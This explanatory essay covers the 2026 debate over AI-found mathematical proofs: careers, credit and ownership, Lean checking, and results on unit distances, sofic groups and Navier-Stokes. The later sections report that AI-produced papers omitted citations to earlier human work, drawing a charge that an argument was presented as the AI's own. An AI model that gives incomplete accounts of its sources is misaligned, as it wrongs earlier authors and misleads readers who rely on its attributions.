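# Mathematicians' jobs, the ownership of AI proofs and the value of proofs humans do not understand: the debate of 2026

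## How mathematicians were paid and credited before the AI proofs

During 2026 AI systems proved hundreds of mathematical statements that had been open for years, some for more than a century, and mathematicians began to argue about what this would do to their profession. The Financial Times reported on the argument late in November, and Мамров (2026), in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ*, summarised the article for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti on 28 November. According to this summary, the article raised three worries: that nobody will need mathematicians any more, that intellectual property rights will not hold, and that a result may be of little use if people obtain it without fully understanding it. RT's *FT* (2026), another summary from the same afternoon, lists the same three.

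The newspaper's leading example was a proof that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented in October. It settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes that polynomial equations cut out. Such a shape has holes of various dimensions, and the conjecture is that a certain class of these features always comes from smaller shapes inside it, which polynomial equations also cut out. Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026) identifies the special case as the one for "CM abelian varieties", doughnut-like shapes, in any number of dimensions, with unusually many symmetries. (OpenAI also published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, the one that stunned leading mathematicians according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The Financial Times example is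 a different proof.)

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the newspaper that the Hodge result had simplified his own work by removing some technical complications. But the proof had not yet been checked, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it yet. He said this put everybody in a very strange position. The article's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved with AI in November. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, thought that proof was in large part a win for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. She was bothered by the growing influence of AI companies on scientific institutions, which she thought could make researchers less equal. She also believed that mathematicians need to know why something is true as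 well as what is true.

Before the AI proofs, universities hired mathematicians for proving theorems, and colleagues honoured them for it. Because a person had to find each proof, some understanding came with it, with little or no extra work.

### Conjecture, proof, theorem

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. It becomes a theorem once it has a proof, which is an argument that reaches the statement by logical steps from accepted starting points. No amount of other evidence makes a conjecture a theorem. Before 2026, computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than ten trillion of the points it concerns, but it was still a conjecture.

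*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits the German mathematician David Hilbert with a strict definition of proof that is about a hundred years old. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next statement may be "n is even".

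The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, write that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete, full of gaps and unspoken assumptions, and quite frequently contain small mistakes. The proofs still work because readers share the writer's background and can fill in what is missing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. According to Fortune, a great proof can run to hundreds of pages, and experts may need months of explanation before they trust it.

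### How a result gets accepted

Mathematicians usually first post a new paper online as a preprint, nearly always on the server arXiv, before any journal has looked at it. If the result matters, specialists start reading within days, and the author travels to give talks and answer questions. Meanwhile the paper goes to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it, which means reading the argument closely, looking for errors and judging whether the result is important enough to print. Referees work anonymously and without pay. The process commonly takes a year for a long paper, and occasionally several.

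The best-known example of refereeing catching an error is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in June 1993, some 350 years after Fermat stated the theorem. Refereeing exposed a serious gap, which Wiles got around in September 1994 with the help of Richard Taylor, and the journal printed the repaired proof in 1995. In a less famous paper, the gap might have gone unnoticed for longer, because referees do not verify every line. They check the places where they expect trouble and rely on signals for the rest, including the quality of the writing. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

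After publication, other mathematicians cite the theorem and build on it, which in practice tests it further, because a false theorem tends to produce contradictions eventually. Some results then get simpler proofs and end up in textbooks. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). It can take decades and earns the people who do it rather little.

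### What a career is built on, and who pays for it

A research career starts with a doctorate, which takes three to six years depending on the country and requires the student to prove something new. Temporary research posts follow, typically lasting two or three years each and often in different countries. Those who get a permanent job usually get it in their thirties. At each step a committee compares candidates by what they have proved, relying heavily on letters from senior mathematicians in the same specialty. The Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, goes only to people under forty, which adds to the pressure to prove important results early.

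The mathematician David Bessis, who regards this system as a mistake, sums up its unwritten rules in *The fall of the theorem economy*: definitions are worth nothing, "expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He is exaggerating a bit for effect, but the attitude is old. G. H. Hardy, in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), called exposition work for second-rate minds. Committees also have a practical reason to favor theorems, because theorems can be counted and compared. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the countable part of mathematics, a residue of the work whose real product is human understanding. If that is right, the profession has been using the residue to measure understanding, which worked tolerably well as long as proving anything hard required a good deal of understanding.

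It was never perfect, even among humans. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) about his early years in the theory of foliations, which studies ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved a series of striking theorems in papers that others found hard to follow. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and warning students away from it, saying that Thurston was cleaning it out. His results were correct, but they left little reward for anyone else who might have worked through the material. Bessis raised the same difficulty about AI with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He imagined somebody tweeting the proof of a big problem while cooking pasta, and asked what would be "the incentives for people to sort out the mess" afterwards.

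Most research mathematicians are university teachers, paid from tuition fees and general public funding. Mathematics departments are as large as they are mainly because engineers, economists and biologists have to take mathematics courses. Doctoral students in the United States also often support themselves by teaching. Some mathematicians have no obligation to teach, such as those employed by the French national research centre CNRS.

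Research grants pay for temporary posts, doctoral students, travel and some relief from teaching, but only for a modest part of a professor's own income. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of the field, normally lets a professor draw no more than two months' salary a year from its grants. For a professor on the usual nine-month university contract, that is at most two of eleven months' pay, or about 18%. Many mathematicians have no grant at all. The rest of a professor's pay is a university salary that covers both teaching and research, and the contract seldom specifies how much is for each.

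So universities choose mathematicians for their theorems, while students and taxpayers mostly fund the jobs. Machines that prove theorems would first disrupt how universities choose whom to hire. The effect on the number of posts is less direct, and depends on whether universities and governments would keep paying for research time that looked unnecessary. András Juhász, an Oxford professor who says he fears for his own job, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies, because people developed so much of it for its beauty and any practical uses turned up later.

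### Credit, priority and ownership

The second worry on the newspaper's list was intellectual property, but much of the quarrelling among mathematicians in 2026 has been about credit. De Toffoli and Duede mention, for instance, a heated dispute in September over how much humans and AI had each contributed to a proof, which has little to do with the law.

An invented example shows how the terms differ. Ruth proves a theorem and posts a preprint in March. Omar, who has never heard of Ruth, posts a different proof of the same theorem in May. Three years later Lena publishes a textbook that explains both proofs clearly, and nearly every student then learns the theorem from her book.

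Ruth has priority, meaning recognition for having been first. Credit is the wider scholarly recognition that people give through citations, authorship and prizes. Ruth and Omar would probably share it, and if colleagues believe that Omar worked independently, they may well name the theorem after both. Lena gets thanks and good reviews, though under Bessis's rules the book might not help her next job application. No court enforces any of this. If a colleague cites only Omar, Ruth can complain and other mathematicians may think less of the colleague, but little else happens.

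Ownership means legal control, and it is assigned differently from credit. Nobody owns the theorem. Ruth and Omar own the copyright in the wording of their papers, unless they signed it over to a journal. Lena owns the copyright in her book and collects the royalties, and she needed no permission to explain their ideas in her own words. Suppose that Ruth works for a company under a contract that makes her results confidential. The company can keep her proof secret. Omar then appears to have priority to anyone outside the company, which legally controls a document that brings nobody credit.

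### How Lean checks a proof

Well before 2026, referees could not always fully check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid a grocer makes with oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales was not satisfied, so he led a project to rewrite it in a form that let a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

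This kind of rewriting is called formalisation, and mathematicians now mostly do it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Language models can also check proofs, but they miss many errors and report some that do not exist. Researchers told Nature that translating proofs into Lean is therefore safer.

A small case shows how it goes. Buzzard's example for Fortune was that you need no calculator to see that 131 times 137 cannot be four million, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one. In Lean, with its standard mathematical library, the proof looks like this:

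```
theorem odd_times_odd (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ m : ℤ, a = 2*m + 1) (hb : ∃ n : ℤ, b = 2*n + 1) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, a * b = 2*k + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use 2*m*n + m + n
  rw [hm, hn]
  ring
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, positive and negative, and ∃ means "there exists". So: if a is twice some whole number plus one, and b is too, then so is their product. The proof starts after "by". The two "obtain" lines take the whole numbers that the assumptions provide and name them m and n. The "use" line proposes a value for k, namely 2mn + m + n. Then "rw" (rewrite) substitutes for a and b, which leaves the equation

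(2m + 1)(2n + 1) = 2(2mn + m + n) + 1,

and "ring" multiplies out both sides and finds 4mn + 2m + 2n + 1 each time. If the author had typed 2mn + m by mistake, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject the proof.

A command like "ring" is a small program that searches for a chain of elementary steps like those in Hilbert's list. Lean passes the finished chain to its kernel, a comparatively small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. A bug in "ring" therefore cannot let a false theorem through; only a fault in the kernel or the machine running it could. Length is no obstacle in principle, because the kernel checks ten million steps the same way it checks ten. It is a problem for human readers, though, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Lean versions are long and often pedantic, unlike the papers mathematicians write for each other.

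Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top is the one the author meant. Suppose somebody types ℚ, the symbol for fractions, instead of ℤ in the third line. Then k may be a fraction, and every whole number equals 2k + 1 for some k (for 6, k = 5/2). Lean will correctly accept a proof of this new statement, which is true but no longer about odd numbers.

Lean proofs can also mislead readers in subtler ways. In the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 because there is no number below zero to return, so a statement that involves subtraction can change its meaning without anyone noticing. An author can also add extra axioms or leave a placeholder where a step should be, so a careful reader asks Lean to print everything the proof assumes. These checks take a minute for a theorem about odd numbers. But a statement about abelian varieties depends on hundreds of definitions,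 and someone who knows the subject has to check that they are the right ones. In October, 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) observed in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

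## May to August 2026: AI solves its first famous problems and mathematicians propose rules

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous geometry conjecture that had stood since 1946. AI had been solving minor open problems since the winter.

### The unit-distance problem

The conjecture comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems and offered money for solutions to many of them. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains the question with nine dots, which make eight pairs an inch apart when placed in a line and twelve when placed in a three-by-three grid.

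Erdős got more pairs of points at distance 1 than the plain grid gives by shrinking the grid. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside has four partners at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5. Four of the twelve lie along its own row and column, and the other eight lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other, which is a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts all twelve at distance 1. Shrinking it by a factor of √1105 instead gives 32 partners, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways than 25 can.

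Erdős used numbers with more and more prime factors of this kind as the grid grew, and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, which would rule out getting n^(1+δ) pairs for ever larger n with any fixed δ above zero.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that do this. Its proof gives no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, had already shown that 0.014 works. This gain is enough to disprove the conjecture, though it is tiny in practice. With that exponent, the guaranteed number of partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹.

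The construction generalises Erdős's. You can read his grid points as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and two points are then one unit apart when their difference has size 1. Erdős stayed in this number system and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. The whole numbers of such a system form a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space of many dimensions. The proof uses systems in which a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point shifts it by one unit in each coordinate, so a point not too near the edge of a bounded window stays inside it.

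The last step is to project the window onto a single coordinate, which is a copy of the plane. This gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart. The number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with the dimension, so the number of partners per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the disproof requires. The construction works only if the lattices do not thin out too quickly in higher dimensions. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that suitable number systems exist, but hardly anyone had connected them with problems about points in the plane.

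### How the model found it, and what experts made of it

According to OpenAI, it was testing a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), without the company's direct involvement. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the writing using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, noticed that most of it was a search for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

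Earlier AI results had been far less impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought on Christmas morning 2025 that a chatbot had solved its first Erdős problem. Within hours somebody pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. They succeeded in January with a different problem, about when certain numbers divide others. By May a team at Google DeepMind had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems with an AI agent. Many of these problems were obscure, and some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had just been ignored. This annoyed Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, so in April he published a list of the ten best. It included the unit-distance problem, which AI solved a month later, to his surprise.

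Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result from an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what AI might do later.

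They were less sure how deep it was. Gowers had at first misheard the news and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a machine might find one by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length, in bits, of the hints an expert would need, and t is the time the expert would then take to reconstruct the argument. (An expert without hints could try all 2^k possible strings of k bits.) "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint, and in context so is "try number fields of increasing degree". Gowers guessed that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than for the best human work on a closely related problem of Erdős's.

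Bloom's explanation for why nobody had found the counterexample earlier is that several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the old construction, and know a rather technical part of number theory. Sawin showed that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives exactly Erdős's old bound again, so even such a mathematician would have seen no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, also in Toronto, had looked for a counterexample in this area and given up. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the people who read the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in the same amount of time, if anyone had given them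 a reason to look.

OpenAI chose these experts, and Tsimerman took a job there in July, so their praise may deserve slightly less weight. But other mathematicians soon used the idea. Within days, a group that included Bloom and Sawin used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. A proof that helps specialists solve their own problems is important by the field's ordinary standards, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) also describes a formalisation that confirms the original proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming only two older theorems that the original paper had cited.

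Wood's one complaint about the paper was that it did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. When a human author fails to cite such work, she wrote, colleagues assume that the author did not know it, but a language model is "in some sense" familiar with all of it. The model had probably used papers on these number systems by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Victor Wang, another of the nine, wondered whether the three had imagined an AI company getting headlines, and possibly money, out of their work.

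### The Leiden Declaration

Other mathematicians had been drafting rules for such cases since the previous autumn. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met at the Lorentz Center of Leiden University. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing the eleven-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) and published it on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group and an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, said in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) that no other writing process had involved so much debate for so short a text.

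The group first sets out what it wants to preserve, such as proofs that anyone with the right training can check, and results with named authors who take the credit and the blame. It then lists the threats. AI can produce wrong arguments that look right, and it often leaves out its sources. Companies announce results in press releases before specialists have had a chance to judge them, and their money may draw researchers towards the problems AI is good at. The group's recommendations have no legal force. Eleven are for individual mathematicians, and others are for mathematical societies, governments and AI companies.

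*Transparency.* Every paper should have a section that discloses the tools used, including language models and proof checkers. Referees who use AI should say how. Authors should make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Societies should insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, and that press releases and blog posts only supplement them. They might also require a human to describe the central arguments in an AI proof.

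*Authors' rights.* The group says that because AI tools are bad at giving sources, anyone who publishes a result obtained with them has a duty to look for the work "that made a new result possible" and credit it. If they cannot do this satisfactorily, the paper should say so. The group also wants authors to have control over their texts. It says that nobody should use these texts as training data without consent, and that publishing contracts should include an opt-out. It asks societies to draft model licences and governments to strengthen the legal protection of authors.

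The group says that human authors alone are responsible for a paper's correctness and for "the completeness and accuracy of citations". Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", it adds that credit and responsibility belong to people and should not go to automated systems.

Some of the other clauses are more political. The group says mathematicians should consider the conduct of AI companies before using their products, even if that delays a result. It also says public money should pay for laboratories independent of industry, and societies should give legal help to researchers who negotiate with companies. It asks companies to meet the same standards it expects of colleagues and to respect employees who speak openly about corporate policy. It admits that mathematicians lack the influence over corporate decisions that they have in academia.

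The declaration had a little over 130 signatories when it came out, according to Gizmodo. Nine days later, Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reported more than 2,100, and by late July there were over 3,000. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's worldwide organisation, endorsed it. Ulrike Tillmann, its vice president, wrote that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour". Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of the declaration.

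Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but declined to sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of 26 July, he explained that the text makes confident assertions where he was uncertain. He had most trouble with its claims about the humanity of authorship. Nobody had credited the unit-distance solution to a human being, and in his view nobody should. He imagined an AI that reads the literature, solves problems and formalises its own proofs, leaving nothing for a person to take credit or responsibility for. He did not see why that should make the results undesirable, and compared them to stars, most of which are not named after astronomers. He thought that if one person gets a proof out of a chatbot and another works out how to explain it, the explainer should get most of the credit.

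He argued that someone who posts a paper on arXiv can hardly ask AI companies not to train on it. He also asked which of the author's rights this training would violate, since mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their papers. He had never much liked the journal system, and would count it as a benefit if a flood of AI papers made it unsustainable.

The signatories might object that this is too quick on training data, since making a paper public does not mean consenting to every use of it.

 

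His point about authorship is stronger, because the clause ties credit to responsibility. Someone can agree that no human deserves credit for the unit-distance proof and still want a named person to be responsible for its mistakes and missing citations.

Gowers nevertheless thought that the declaration had done a lot of good. He worried mainly that people would stop spending the years it takes to become an expert, leaving a vast literature that no community understands. Another mathematician, Kirwin Hampshire, found the declaration far too soothing and called it "a well-muffled scream", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

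### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller made in 1939, is about undoing polynomial maps. Such a map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, you can undo the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) by subtracting the square of the second entry from the first. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point, with a minus sign if it flips the orientation. In the example it is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. This is true for one variable, since a polynomial with constant nonzero slope is a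 straight line.

Alpöge's map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it gives the same output for three different points. That output could have come from any of the three, so the map cannot be undone and the conjecture is false.

Checking this takes only algebra, since it involves multiplying out the determinant and substituting the three points. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that somebody had verified it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. The Leiden group's objection to announcing results informally has little force in a case like this, where any specialist can quickly confirm the whole claim. But the formula does not explain why it works, and Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, whom Alpöge credited with suggesting the problem, said that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

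### Ten results on 1 August

Two weeks later OpenAI published solutions to, or major advances on, ten problems, all produced by an internal version of its next model, Astra. Some of the results were about how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space and how large an error-correcting code can be. Others settled three more Erdős problems or showed that a lattice problem related to cryptography is hard to solve even approximately. The manuscripts came to 249 pages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) notes that all ten had Lean certificates with no step left unproven.

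OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, based on the prices OpenAI charges for an existing model. Willison (2026), who took this as the cost of each solution, remarked that the company had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

The proof that non-sofic groups exist struck group theorists most. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and its multiplication table lists what you get from doing any two in a row. The whole numbers form an infinite group, in which "add 3" and "add 4" combine to "add 7". You can imitate this group by putting a thousand points in a circle and letting "add 3" move every point three places along. For small numbers, the imitation gives the right answers, and different numbers move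 the points by different amounts. A group is sofic if you can imitate every finite part of its table like this, by rearranging a finite set of points. The imitation may go wrong at some points, provided you can make their share as small as you like.

Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every group is sofic. For more than twenty-five years nobody knew of one that was not. Rényi Institute (2026), the Budapest research institute's account of the proof, names two earlier results that it depends on:

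- In 2016 Gábor Kun studied imitations of groups with property (T), a strong kind of rigidity. If you link the points that the group's basic operations connect, you get a network. Kun proved that after negligible changes it splits into expanders, which are networks so well connected that you cannot separate a large part without cutting many links.
- In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied good imitations that consist of one expander. They looked at a further group whose operations commute with those of the rigid one, meaning that the order makes no difference. They proved that finite groups must be able to copy such a group exactly, one finite part at a time.

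Kun's theorem produces many expanders, so Astra's proof matches the separate pieces and extracts from them the single expander that the Kun–Thom theorem needs. It then takes a large group that contains a rigid group and a copy of Thompson's group V, where the operations of the rigid group commute with those of V. If the large group were sofic, finite groups could copy V exactly, part by part. Mathematicians already knew this is impossible, so the large group is not sofic.

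In *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026), Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought the main novelty was the statement of the key step. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it but might never have thought of stating it, because the paper suggests countless possible extensions, many of them surely false. An AI model has the time to try them. By the evening of the announcement, he had combined the new step with familiar techniques to build a different non-sofic group.

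### What OpenAI owed the earlier authors

OpenAI originally said the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". For sofic groups this was misleading at best, because the Kun–Thom paper was seven years old and supplied half the machinery, though OpenAI could argue that nobody had come closer to an actual example. The company withdrew the claim on 3 August. It had acknowledged the debt in the manuscript from the start, naming both earlier works as the principal inputs, according to the Rényi Institute. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Fournier-Facio said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution, and blamed a "big PR machine" for the rest.

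The accusation of misconduct in that headline came from Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and concerned a different result, on packing balls. Miller said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called the practice deliberate and "completely systematic". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards "generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper that week.

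Human authors owe it to earlier authors to search the literature seriously before publishing and to promptly correct any omissions readers find. For example, after Fournier-Facio posted the first version of his own note, two colleagues told him about missing citations. He added them and thanked both colleagues by name, and nobody would call the original omissions misconduct.

By this standard, OpenAI owed Kun and Thom a citation in the paper and an accurate announcement. The paper cited them, but the accurate announcement came two days late. Thom does not seem to dispute that OpenAI was first. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026), which he co-wrote, credited OpenAI with the first proof that a non-sofic group exists.

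Miller has a better case. If the argument was in his 2016 paper, a human author would have had to cite it, even after finding it independently. Whether leaving it out was misconduct depends on what the author knew. The US government's definition of misconduct, which applies to research it funds, includes plagiarism but excludes honest error, and it requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. To support his charge that OpenAI acted deliberately, Miller would need evidence of what its staff knew, and Scientific American reported none. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the model took the argument from his paper or worked it out independently.

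Still, OpenAI had less excuse in August than a human author making a first mistake. Wood had pointed out the same fault in the May paper, and the Leiden group had asked in June for an active search for sources. A mathematician who ignored two warnings would get little sympathy from colleagues, even if nobody could prove bad faith.

It is also harder to say who should have done the search. OpenAI wrote that claiming human authorship for an AI proof would be a misrepresentation, and that its staff had prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Its position on credit is reasonable and close to what Gowers thinks. But the responsibility described in the Leiden Declaration covers citations as well as correctness. Only the people who prepared the manuscripts could have checked the references, and the paper on non-sofic groups named none of those people. Fournier-Facio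 complained that readers can send corrections only when a paper has a named author with an email address.

A more thorough search would presumably have found Miller's paper, which had been in print for years. The next dispute was about unpublished work, where such a search would not have helped.

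## September 2026: the dispute over credit for the Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July, had spent about a year on closely related problems. In a statement published the night before the announcement, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt on the problem only after word of their progress reached the company.

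### The problem and the role of the external force

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves along. The right side is the sum of the push of the pressure, the drag of friction, and f, an external force such as gravity or the thrust of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

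Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or could "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that a real fluid consists of molecules and cannot blow up, so the answer has no immediate practical use.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statement A is that every smooth flow in infinite space stays smooth when there is no external force. Statement C is that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth external force. B and D are the same two statements for flows that are periodic in space. A and C could both be true, because flows might always stay smooth without a force even if a carefully chosen force can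 make one break down.

OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that a smooth force stirs into a vortex. The vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning ever faster as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

Even with a force allowed, blow-up is hard to prove. You can put almost any motion into the equation, including one that blows up, and solve for the force f, but f will normally blow up as well. A proof requires a motion that blows up while the enormous terms cancel so exactly that f stays smooth.

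Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to look for such motions, starting with Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral thesis in 2021. Tao (2026) outlines the idea in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation can be written as N(u) = f, where f is the external force and N stands for everything else. The method begins with a gentle flow u₁ that needs a force f₁. It then adds a finer ripple u₂, which is fairly large but chosen so that N(u₁ + u₂) differs from N(u₁) by only a tiny extra force. It continues adding ever finer ripples without end. The ripples can add up to an infinite speed while the extra forces add up to something finite.

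The force also has to be smooth, meaning that you can differentiate it any number of times. Each time you differentiate a ripple such as sin(kx), you multiply its size by k, so the extra forces must shrink faster than any power of k as the ripples get finer. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, blow up in this way, but only with a force that was not smooth.

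### From the August breakthrough to the announcement

Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. They described their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer, and they used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they succeeded for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, a related two-dimensional model. Lean confirmed the Euler proof on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it for publication.

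OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. The rumour soon spread online. A post predicting that Claude had solved Navier-Stokes, collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, got 3.4 million views over a weekend. Buckmaster had also heard versions of the rumour and, by his account, wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that it might be about him and that he and Alpöge would publish soon.

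Meanwhile, almost 100 of OpenAI's agents had solved the version of the Euler problem with no external force in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier-Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to combine the most useful findings of different groups. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. OpenAI's Astra model took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

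The Navier-Stokes work used about 130 billion of the whole effort's 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier-Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Quanta Magazine that he estimated the cost at several million dollars. The company had reported a cost of about $2,000 for all ten August results.

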